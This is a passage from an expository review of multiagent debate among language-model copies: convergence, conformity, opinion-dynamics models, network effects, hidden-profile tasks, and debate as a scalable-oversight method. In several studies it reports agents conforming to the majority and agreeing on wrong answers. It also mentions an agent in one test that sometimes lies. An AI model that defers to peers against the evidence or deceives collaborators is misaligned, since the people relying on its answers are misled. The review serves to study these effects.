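*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the procedure that later experiments have adapted. The copies first answer alone, then read each other's responses and all answer again at the same time, for a fixed number of rounds. If they still differ at the end, the most common answer usually becomes the group's answer.

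In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered that there were 225 gems, and another gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the second copy's solution, the first changed its answer to 560, and one round later to 595.

Du and colleagues mainly ran debates among three copies of a ChatGPT model over two rounds. The debating groups solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote among copies that never communicated. In some debates, all the copies started with wrong answers and still ended with the right one. The debates almost always ended in agreement, though nothing in theory guarantees this. Du and colleagues describe the copies as "agreeable" and suggest that training on human feedback may be the cause. Prompts that encouraged the copies to put more trust in their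 own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Later work has been less favourable to debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that debate's advantage over voting can depend on how the software extracts each copy's final answer. With an earlier extraction method, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% on school mathematics problems after debating and 67.0% by voting alone. When the copies had to write their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting alone 94.0%. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone averaged 76.9%, while debate averaged 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five.

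### Three copies, with and without contact

Accuracy does not show whether the copies still disagree. Batra and colleagues measured both accuracy and disagreement in the three-copy debates from the streaming example. Their 2,400 questions fall into three equal groups: knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, which includes whether to help with a risky request. Of these questions, 1,700 have a reference answer. The main debates lasted three rounds after the initial answers, and debates on a subset of 600 questions lasted twelve. Both sets had reflection controls of the same length, in which the copies reconsidered their answers alone.

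| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially split groups that were unanimous at round 12, debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same, reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Groups with no change of answer after round 1, debate | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| The same, reflection | 80% | 14% | 67% |
| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with a vote on the initial answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
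| Unanimous wrong answers after three rounds, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

When the copies reconsidered their answers alone, almost two-thirds of the split groups stayed divided, so most of the convergence came from reading each other's answers. The convergence also happened early, since the debating groups changed by only half a percentage point between rounds 6 and 11, although they wrote about eight million tokens.

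Among groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, between 73% and 83% ended with the initial majority's answer, depending on the model. This helps explain why accuracy hardly changed while unanimous errors became more common. Suppose three copies are each right 60% of the time, independently. Their majority is right about 65% of the time, and all three are wrong only 6% of the time. If the odd one out always switches to the majority's answer, the group is still right 65% of the time, but all three are now wrong 35% of the time.

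The real groups showed a similar but less extreme pattern. When the initial majority was wrong, debating copies of Qwen and Llama unanimously settled on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, under reflection. On questions that had initially divided the copies, three debating copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 effective independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 under reflection. Counting three matching answers as three pieces of evidence would therefore greatly overstate the support for that answer.

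The gain in accuracy on Llama was too small to distinguish from zero. Batra and colleagues used three small models, with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights each, because they wanted to examine the models' internal calculations. Larger models may be harder to sway.

### What makes a copy change its answer

Each copy writes out some reasoning before it gives a new answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning leads to the change, using responses in which a copy had changed its answer. They gave the model the same context again but made it answer without writing any reasoning first. Then they checked whether this forced answer matched the copy's new answer.

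In debate, the forced answer already matched the copy's new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma, compared with 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6% under reflection. So in about half or more of the changes made during debate, the copy had in effect switched as soon as it read the others' answers, and the reasoning it wrote afterwards supported a choice it had already made. The lower figures for reflection make sense because the only earlier answer in the context is the copy's own, which a forced answer will tend to repeat.

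Two further tests on Qwen checked whether the result was a side effect of the method. Adding meaningless filler text before the forced answer left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Adding the model's reasoning about a different question cut the gap from 43 points to under 5. The second result is harder to interpret, because most of the reduction came from the reflection runs, where the share of matches rose from 22% to 48%.

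The copies are still influenced by the arguments they read. Batra and colleagues removed either the answers or the reasoning from the other copies' messages and measured the odds that a copy would choose the other side's answer over its own previous one. On Qwen, seeing only the answers typically multiplied those odds by about 1.8, seeing only the reasoning by 3.7, and seeing both by 7.

In a separate test, a message had more influence if the prompt described its source as having a strong record on similar questions rather than a poor one. Describing the source as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public made less difference in all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description.

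The copies also favoured whichever answer the prompt presented as their own. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two answers without changing the text, so that another copy's answer appeared as the reader's own previous answer and the reader's real answer appeared as someone else's. This typically multiplied the odds in favour of the answer now labelled as the reader's own by 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving an answer to a different place in the prompt changed the odds by only about 3%.

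This matters especially for copies of one model, because after an exchange that label is the main difference left between their contexts. A lone dissenter therefore has little else in its context that favors keeping its answer. On Qwen, the label had a much weaker effect than the other copies' messages combined, which is consistent with how often dissenters switched to the others' answer.

### Debate as a martingale

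Choi and colleagues proposed a mathematical model to explain why debate improves accuracy so little. In the model, each copy has a weight for every possible answer and chooses each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is correct. Three copies each start with a weight of 3 for A and 2 for B, so each answers A with probability 3/5. After one round, each copy's weight for A is 3 plus the number of copies that answered A, out of a total weight of 8.

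| Copies that answer A | Probability | New chance of answering A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

If we multiply each new chance by its probability and add up the results, we get 60% again. A single debate may move the copies towards or away from the right answer, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

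The expected chance of answering A stays the same after a round, whatever the starting weights. If the total weight is S and the chance of answering A is p, then A has weight pS. A round with n copies adds n to the total weight and, on average, np to A's weight. The expected new chance is therefore (pS + np)/(S + n), which equals p.

The result requires each copy's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the copies it reads, including itself. Identical copies that all read each other always meet this condition, because they start with the same weights and count the same answers. They may not meet it if each copy reads only some of the others. The model also counts every answer equally, so a copy with a good argument has no more influence than a copy with a bad one.

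Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual copies over five rounds. For Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed at 80% on medical questions and 79% on a sentence-completion test, as predicted. On formal logic, it fell from 49% to 40%, so their description of the results as essentially flat doesn't fit that test.

The average can stay constant even if the copies stop disagreeing. If every debate ended with all the copies certain of one answer, and that answer was right 60% of the time, the average would still be 60%. In this model, identical copies that all read each other never disagree in the sense of having different weights. They only draw different answers from the same probabilities, much as the three copies probably did when they split over streaming.

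The model also predicts much less convergence than Batra and colleagues observed. In the example above, the chance that all three copies give the same answer rises from 28% to 31% after one round, then levels off at about 38% because three new answers matter less and less as the weights grow. Other starting weights give different figures but the same slowdown. Among real copies, more than nine in ten of the split groups became unanimous. Counting answers may explain why accuracy stayed roughly level, but real copies follow each other much more readily than the model assumes.

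Debate can raise accuracy on average if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this happens in the model if copies report their confidence along with their answers, take each other's confidence into account, and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result by training models to criticize what they read, so that their private criticism tends to favour the right answer.

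Choi and colleagues tried a cruder method, in which each copy adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. Average accuracy after five rounds was 75.8%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate, but a simple vote before any debate was still more accurate. This method improves accuracy by making the copies conform more, so it does not preserve disagreement.

### A panel of seven different models

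Shu found convergence even among models that don't share weights, as copies do. The panel of seven judges that assessed computer code used models from seven providers, so its results apply to copies only by analogy. The judges ran at temperature 0 and gave their verdicts first alone and then over three rounds of debate. In each round, a judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each of the other judges.

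The share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round and reached 99.3% by the third. Leaving out ties, 96.3% of the verdict changes in the first round were towards the majority the judge had just seen. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one judge had dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and no judge dissented on any of them.

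To find out what had caused the agreement, Shu then repeated the first round with different information. On the 280 pieces of code with usable results in every version, 43.2% of panels were unanimous at the start.

| What each judge received before its second verdict | Unanimous panels afterwards |
|---|---|
| A request to take a second careful look, with nothing from the other judges | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts, with standard phrases as reasons | 78.2% |
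| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | about 94% |

The second look alone therefore reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing the judges the real verdicts increased that share to 91.5%, and adding the reasons raised unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points. The judges changed about as many verdicts in all four versions, so seeing other verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. When the judges were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes still went towards the apparent majority.

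The second look had a much larger effect here than reflection did in the study by Batra and colleagues. At least 71% of Shu's split panels became unanimous after a second look, while only about 36% of the split groups of copies in the other study were unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection. One likely reason is that Batra and colleagues ran their copies at temperature 1.0, so random draws could create new splits in every round. Shu's judges made almost no random choices, and they may have corrected hasty first verdicts when asked to look again carefully.

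Shu's main figures describe relatively easy cases. If the software could not read any judge's verdict on a piece of code, Shu dropped that piece from the rest of the experiment. Only 291 of the 600 pieces remained in every round, and the dropped ones were much more likely to have divided the judges 4–3. But most of the unreadable verdicts came from one judge, and when Shu left that judge out, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

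### Opinion questions and changes of tone

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. Qian had committees of AI models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some committees were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others combined different models. Each member first chose an option and wrote a paragraph explaining it. The members then replied to each other one at a time, either in pairs for four turns or in groups of three for five turns.

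With every reply, a member privately recorded which option it currently chose and how much it agreed with the message it was answering. The other members saw only the reply, so Qian could compare what a member told them with the option it had recorded. Each turn also came with an instruction to be friendly and look for common ground, one to be hostile and test every position for weaknesses, or no instruction about tone.

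Tone greatly changed how much the members agreed with each other's messages. When copies of Terra debated in pairs, they strongly agreed with 92.3% of the messages they answered under friendly instructions, 87.3% with no instruction and 16.7% under hostile instructions. Most replies under hostile instructions still agreed on balance, but with reservations. Members rarely changed their options. Across all the committees, they had the same option at their last turn as before the debate in between 92.2% and 96.6% of the comparisons.

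Qian also secretly instructed one member to argue against the message it was answering, though only in committees of different models. The member that received this reply disagreed in return 76.0% of the time, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates, but it changed its option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%.

### How the results fit together

The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Batra and colleagues counted how many split groups became unanimous, while Qian counted how many members kept their option, including members no one had disagreed with. Suppose 100 pairs of copies answer a question, and 90 pairs agree from the start. If one copy in each of the other 10 pairs switches to its partner's option, every pair ends in agreement, but 190 of the 200 copies, or 95%, still have the option they began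 with.

That is about the share Qian found for pairs of Terra copies. Few of those pairs probably disagreed at the start, because the copies strongly agreed with most of each other's messages when they had no instruction about tone. A figure above 90% is therefore weak evidence that disagreement lasts, since it may mostly describe members that had nothing to disagree about.

The initial spread of answers also matters more than whether a question is about facts or opinions. Batra and colleagues found that, compared with reflection, debate raised the share of unanimous Qwen groups by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs such as streaming and 34 points on public policy. The increase was only 20 points on academic problems, where we might expect more convergence because someone can point out an error. Debate made almost no difference on clear moral questions, where the copies had agreed from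 the start.

Some of Qian's copies did keep disagreeing, so counting does not explain all of the difference. In 77 of the sampled turns between pairs of Terra copies, a copy answered a message that had leaned towards disagreeing with it. In 16 of these turns, the copy strongly agreed with the criticism and then changed its option. In 60, it continued to disagree and almost never changed its option. One pair could supply several of these turns, so they are not 77 separate disputes, but they show that copies of one model can keep disagreeing for at least a few messages.

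Several features of Qian's set-up may have made this easier. A pair has no majority for a dissenter to join. Terra is a stronger and newer model than those Batra and colleagues used. Qian's prompt also tells each member that its position may stay the same, and that it shouldn't change its position merely because it has to report one. Batra and colleagues instead followed a protocol from Choi and colleagues that tells each copy to use the others' opinions as advice "to revise your recent opinion". No one has varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

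A copy that keeps its option may also be staying consistent with its own earlier text. Qian could read the answer probabilities of two models in the mixed committees. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the option it would choose an average probability of 45.9% before answering and 93.0% once its answer was in its context. This resembles the effect of the "own opinion" label in the experiment by Batra and colleagues. Restarting such a copy without its earlier answer might remove much of its apparent conviction.

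Even when a model switches options, its underlying view may barely change. In one of Qian's mixed debates, Terra first said that homosexuality was "not a moral issue", because a sexual orientation harms no one. Another model argued that, in a survey, this might look like avoiding the question. Terra switched to "morally acceptable", but it had mainly changed how it read the question, and it still held that same-sex and heterosexual relationships should meet the same standards.

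This was one of the few cases in which a member learned something it had not already considered from a reply. Qian argues that such cases are rare because all the members start from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of telling them to disagree. None of these experiments tested that recommendation. They used two to seven members, lasted at most twelve rounds, and gave every member the same question and no private documents. Copies that have worked on different files would have real evidence to exchange, and might have better reasons both to disagree at first and to agree later.

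## Which communication rules let a minority view survive?

In most debates among copies of one model, each copy reads every other copy's answer and then replaces its own. Developers can instead let each copy read only a few other answers, keep showing it its own first answer, or make it wait before it reads any others. Long before language models existed, statisticians and sociologists studied such rules with simple mathematical models in which each group member's opinion is a number between 0 and 1. For a copy of a language model, this number could be its probability of answering "stream".

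### Models of opinion exchange

In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the statistician Morris DeGroot had each member repeatedly replace its opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including its own. If x_i(t) is member i's opinion after t rounds, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to member j, then

x_i(t + 1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

where each member's weights add up to 1. All the opinions approach a single value if every member can influence every other, directly or through others, and each gives some weight to its own current opinion. (Without that last condition, two members could swap opinions forever.) If three members start at 0, 1 and 1 and weight everyone equally, they all move to 2/3. The minority member has affected the result, but nobody holds its view any more.

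Members that give more weight to their own current opinions still converge, but more slowly. Suppose two members start at 0 and 1, and each puts a weight of 0.9 on its own opinion and 0.1 on the other's. The gap between them shrinks to 80% of its previous size each round, so it is 0.8 after one round and about 0.11 after ten.

The sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed one thing in *Social Influence and Opinions* (1990). In their model, each member keeps a fixed weight, s, on its first opinion:

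x_i(t + 1) = s x_i(0) + (1 − s) Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Suppose two members start at 0 and 1, and s = 1/2, so each member's new opinion is half its starting opinion and half the group average. The average is 0.5, so the first member moves to ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. The average of 0.25 and 0.75 is still 0.5, so the two opinions stay at 0.25 and 0.75 in every later round.

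If only the member that started at 0 has this anchor, the other member keeps moving towards it, and both end at 0. In a larger connected group with only one anchored member, everyone eventually adopts that member's first opinion.

Bounded-confidence models, such as the one Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, assume that members ignore opinions too far from their own. Suppose five members start at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and each repeatedly averages only the opinions within 0.25 of its own. The lower three settle at 0.2 and the upper two at 0.85, and the two groups don't influence each other. If members instead accepted opinions up to 0.55 away, those at 0.3 and 0.8 would connect the groups, and all five would reach the same opinion.

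The usual debate procedure is closest to DeGroot's model, because the prompt shows each copy its latest answer rather than its first. Batra and colleagues found that copies favoured whichever answer the prompt labelled as their own. This is like giving more weight to one's current opinion, which slows convergence without stopping it. To anchor a copy as Friedkin and Johnsen's model requires, a developer would have to keep something in its context that the other copies could not replace, such as its first answer or a document that only it had read.

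Bounded confidence is harder to reproduce. A language model processes every message in its context, so the developer would have to train or instruct it to disregard opinions far from its own, or have the software filter them out. A yes-or-no question has no intermediate answers, so copies that ignored the opposite answer would never be influenced by the other side.

### Following the majority

Language models usually choose an option rather than give a number, and they don't simply average the answers they see. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) tested how large groups of copies choose between options, using ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each copy in a group started with one of two arbitrary options. The software repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it the current choices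 of all the others, and asked it to choose again. The copies had no memory of earlier choices and were not told to agree.

The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the formula that fitted nearly all the models. Let m be the share of the group that favours option A minus the share that favours option B. A copy then picks A with probability

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the study calls the majority force, measures how strongly copies follow the majority. If 60% of the group favours A, m is 0.2. A copy with β = 1 then picks A about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split, while a copy with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time, so the majority grows.

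If β is below 1, neither option keeps a majority for long. If β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size (about 2 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000), the group soon becomes unanimous. Between these values, a minority can persist. With β = 1.5, for example, a large group settles at about 93% for one option and 7% for the other. But the copies have no memory, so each has the same 7% chance of picking the minority option whenever its turn comes, and no copy holds that option for long.

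In most models, the pull toward the majority view weakened as groups grew. Copies of Llama 3 70B could reach consensus in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o in groups of about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo in groups of about 1,000. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached consensus at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the group size at which copies could still agree rose steeply with capability, so a large group probably wouldn't do much to protect a minority view among copies of today's models.

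The experiment gave copies little reason to hold out because, as Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, it had no correct answer, no reward and no private information. A copy that sees only a list of other copies' choices has no basis for choosing except what the majority chose. A shared purpose can also unite agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that over 90% of the 533 OpenAI agents active on a shared channel during part of July 2026 quickly joined a common project.

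### When the model has a preference

In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of real opinions and nine models. They added a term, h, for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Suppose β is 2 and 90% of a group starts with option B, so m is −0.8. If h is 0.2, a copy would pick A 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 8% of the time in this one. That is less than the 10% who already favour A, so the minority shrinks even though every copy leans towards A. If h is 0.4, a copy would pick A 83% of the time in an evenly divided group and 17% of the time in this one, so the minority grows and eventually becomes the majority.

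In experiments, fifty copies of Gemma 3 27B moved towards "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between it and "biological sex classification". When 90% of them started with "biological sex classification", nearly every run ended there. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the copies always returned to renewable energy, however few had favoured it at the start.

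So a minority of copies has a good chance of recovering if it favours the model's default view. An unusual idea is neither supported by the majority nor favoured by the model. This is a serious drawback if many copies are being run to find answers that the model would not usually give.

The same study added stubborn agents that never changed their answers. When 35 of them joined the 50 copies of Gemma, they shifted the group to the other position on gender, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. Stubborn agents had much less effect here than an anchored member has in the averaging models, because copies that follow the majority give a small minority less influence than is proportional to its size.

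Agreement in a group may have little to do with conformity. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a grid where each could read only its four nearest neighbours. In the models De Nobili analyzed, the agents agreed mainly because they shared a built-in bias towards one answer, and much less because they followed their neighbours. In that case, restricting communication does not help a minority view survive, because no agent may have held one.

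### Variety and randomness

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) uses a similar model to work out when a small shared bias takes over a group. This is likely when λρN/T is greater than about 1, where N is the number of copies, ρ is the share of the others that each copy reads, λ is the strength of conformity and T is the sampling temperature. By this formula, letting each copy read half as many others has the same effect as doubling the temperature.

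Okawa tested this with choices that had no correct answer, such as the letter "O" or "I", so any strong agreement reflected a bias. Sparser reading and more randomness both weakened the agreement, as did mixing models. On a scale where −1 and 1 both mean unanimity, groups running on one model finished between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed groups finished between −0.5 and 0.2.

A less expensive option is to run copies of one model at slightly different temperatures, such as 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. In tests on recommending investments and judging the quality of AI responses, these mixed groups were less biased and performed better than groups of copies at a single temperature. But the extra variety may again be only randomness, so the groups may have become less biased without any copy consistently holding a minority view.

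### Sparse networks and shared conventions

Reducing the connections between copies does not necessarily preserve their differences for long. The clearest evidence comes from the naming game, in which pairs of players gain points by choosing the same name. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 copies played it with ten letters as the possible names. The software paired copies at random, and each copy could remember only its last five games. The copies' instructions did not mention that they belonged to a larger group.

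With all four models in the study, the group settled on a single letter, and with three of them it did so within about 15 rounds. In one case that the study examined closely, a copy that matched its partner in its first game kept the same letter 99.4% of the time, while a copy that failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. The points gave copies a reason to abandon a rare letter, and they would not have that reason when forming an opinion about schools.

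Groups sometimes favoured a particular name even when single copies had no initial preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction could also reverse a preference. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single copy of Llama preferred "straight", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". Asking copies one at a time therefore may not reveal which view will be in the minority once they interact.

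In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running that many language models would have cost too much, so they used recorded probabilities of how four models respond to every possible memory of the last five games. In some groups any agent could meet any other, while in others each agent had four fixed partners.

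For the model QwQ, having four partners delayed consensus by a factor of up to 12, while having 16 delayed it by a factor of at most 1.8. Groups with sparse connections still nearly always agreed in the end. In one case, Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" always reached consensus if each had four fixed partners, but stayed divided if any agent could meet any other.

Fixed partners help small pockets of agreement survive for a while. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's partners before each game, groups typically reached consensus 14% faster, and the ten slowest cases sped up by 45%. A developer who wants differences to last longer should therefore keep copies in stable small teams instead of constantly regrouping them.

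A minority's position in the network can matter more than its size. Passaro and colleagues took groups that had already agreed on one of two words and added committed agents that always used the other. In the most uneven network, committed agents placed at random typically had to make up 16% of the group to overturn the convention. The threshold was only 3% when they had the most connections and 35% when they had the fewest. A copy that hundreds of others read can therefore spread a minority view, or a mistake, far more easily than one at the edge of the network.

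### When delay helps a group find the truth

Slower consensus can be valuable if members use the extra time to gather evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that was in fact better. Each scientist used whichever treatment seemed better, shared the results with neighbours in a network, and updated their beliefs by the laws of probability. If the new treatment did badly by chance in early trials, everyone could abandon it, and then nobody would gather the evidence that might have corrected the mistake.

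In Zollman's simulations, scientists arranged in a ring, each sharing results with two neighbours, found the better treatment more often, but more slowly, than scientists who all shared with one another. A bad run of results could spread through the fully connected group at once, while in the ring some scientists kept testing the new treatment because they had not yet heard about those results.

In a simplified example, five copies of a program each test a new bug fix ten times. The fix works 60% of the time, and a copy abandons it if it worked in fewer than half of the tests that copy knows about. If the copies pool their 50 results, there is about a 6% chance that they all abandon the fix. If they keep their results to themselves, each copy has a 17% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all five do is only about 1 in 8,000. Separate testing therefore makes each copy less reliable,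 but makes it almost certain that at least one will keep the fix.

This benefit depends partly on members trying different options. Zollman's scientists did so because they started with different beliefs. Copies with identical contexts may all prefer the same bug fix, in which case the developer would have to tell some of them to test another. The members must also produce new evidence. If three copies discuss streaming using only what they learned in training, they run no new tests, so restricting their communication would only postpone agreement.

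Disagreement must also end eventually if the group is to settle on the truth. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that either limited communication or stubborn starting beliefs could keep a group from abandoning a promising option, but that with both at once, members could remain divided indefinitely. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that sparse communication helps mainly on hard problems, where the group is small, each member gathers little data, and the options differ only slightly. On easier problems, full communication is faster and about as reliable.

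In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito propose letting language-model agents exchange information but make their own decisions, without a vote or an instruction to agree. The group then keeps some of its variety, which they argue can help it adapt when its environment changes.

### When only one copy has the decisive fact

A minority view may also rest on information the rest of the group lacks. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong choice and the facts only individual members have point to the right one. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (2025) describes a version for language models in which the members do not know that their information differs.

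Suppose four copies must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about Ana, and each knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. Each copy therefore knows three points in Ana's favour and only one in Ben's, although together they know four in Ben's. If the copies shared only their preferences, all four would vote for Ana, and neither averaging nor further voting would change that.

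Anthropic tested groups of four agents in scenarios of this kind, including hiring, investing and buying property. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed two options and then voted. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, and in between 17% and 36% with the other models. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so some groups did worse than chance.

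A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the models could combine the evidence once they had it. The groups failed because agents did not share the facts or did not act on them. Anthropic compares this with human groups, where people often don't volunteer what only they know, or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. Mythos 5 did better, which shows that a capable model can overcome much of the problem, but its groups still failed in about one episode in seven.

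Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could also cause errors, because the dissenter may be wrong or dishonest. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting or more sceptical in general would improve results on one of these tests and worsen them on the other.

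With hidden profiles, it might work better if every copy listed its relevant facts before any copy stated a preference. The copies would then have no consensus to defer to while deciding what to mention. If all the facts fit into one context, the developer could also give them to a single copy, the setup that did best in Anthropic's test. This would remove the copies' different viewpoints but keep the information that made those differences valuable.

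### Private first answers and speaking order

When members do start with different answers, it matters whether they commit to them before hearing from anyone else. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) ran more than 30,000 debates about everyday moral dilemmas. The models either answered simultaneously in each round or took turns, with later speakers reading the earlier verdicts first. The debates were between different models, so they are only indirect evidence about copies.

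Whether the models answered simultaneously or in turn greatly affected GPT-4.1. In simultaneous debates, it later changed its first verdict on no more than 3.1% of dilemmas. But when the models took turns, each verdict it read before answering in a round multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by about 9. Earlier speakers' verdicts in the same round had almost no effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

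When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with 66% when the two models answered simultaneously. Between 9% and 17% of simultaneous debates were still unresolved after four rounds, depending on the pair of models. When three models took turns, they reached consensus on almost every dilemma.

This is good evidence that private first answers reveal disagreements that would otherwise never appear, but weaker evidence that they make those disagreements last. Batra and colleagues' copies also gave their first answers privately, and they nearly always converged later. The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the dissent it preserved was correct. Still, it is easy to ask copies to answer before they read anything from the others, and doing so gives the developer a record of any minority view that later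 disappears.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told models to prioritize convincing their opponent. The models then changed their verdicts less often and reached consensus much less often. So a developer can make disagreement last just by asking for it, but it's unclear how valuable that disagreement is.

### Assigned opponents

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known use of assigned opponents. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which has given the more truthful and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so a judge could supervise systems that know more than the judge does. In an early experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, this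 raised the accuracy of a simple image classifier acting as judge from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Unlike the copies in an ordinary debate, these opponents don't have to reach agreement. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, this means each opponent puts all its weight on its starting position, and only the judge can change position. It also matters that each side has an opponent, because a single member with a fixed position could otherwise pull the whole group towards its view.

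Later tests used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues gave models a story and had them argue for opposite answers to a question about it. The judges had not read the story. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped judges who lacked a text the debaters had read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

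The evidence for improved accuracy is stronger for assigning opponents than for the other rules, but mainly where the opponents can show the judge something new. Having copies answer privately first is better for finding out whether they already disagree. Limiting communication makes most sense when copies can run their own tests in the meantime.

A copy assigned to oppose the others usually argues for a view without holding it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, and the debaters would have switched sides if the researchers had swapped their assignments. We can predict from a copy's role what it will argue, but not what it would answer without the role.

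A view that a copy was assigned to defend can still be useful, because a quotation from the story is equally good evidence whoever found it. However, the judge should give no weight to the fact that the copy defends the answer or keeps defending it, since it would do so whatever the objections were. But if a copy that is free to change its mind reads a strong objection and still disagrees, that may be a sign that the objection has a weakness.

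## Can prompts, memories or separate training give copies lasting viewpoints?

When a developer deletes the instruction that told a copy which side to argue, that copy differs from the others only in what it has already written. A viewpoint might last longer if it came from a deeper difference, such as a long private history or different weights. The table lists the main options from shallowest to deepest.

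| What differs | Where the difference lies | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | A few lines of context | Deleting the lines |
| Documents and private memories | A long context, or files that feed into it | Sharing or deleting the files |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights | Detaching the adapter |
| Identity number in a shared network | One input, and the weights that respond to it | Giving every copy the same number |
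| Separately trained weights | The whole network | Reloading the original weights |

Deeper differences between copies generally take more resources to create, but they don't guarantee different opinions. Two networks with different weights can still give the same answer to every question.

### Role prompts

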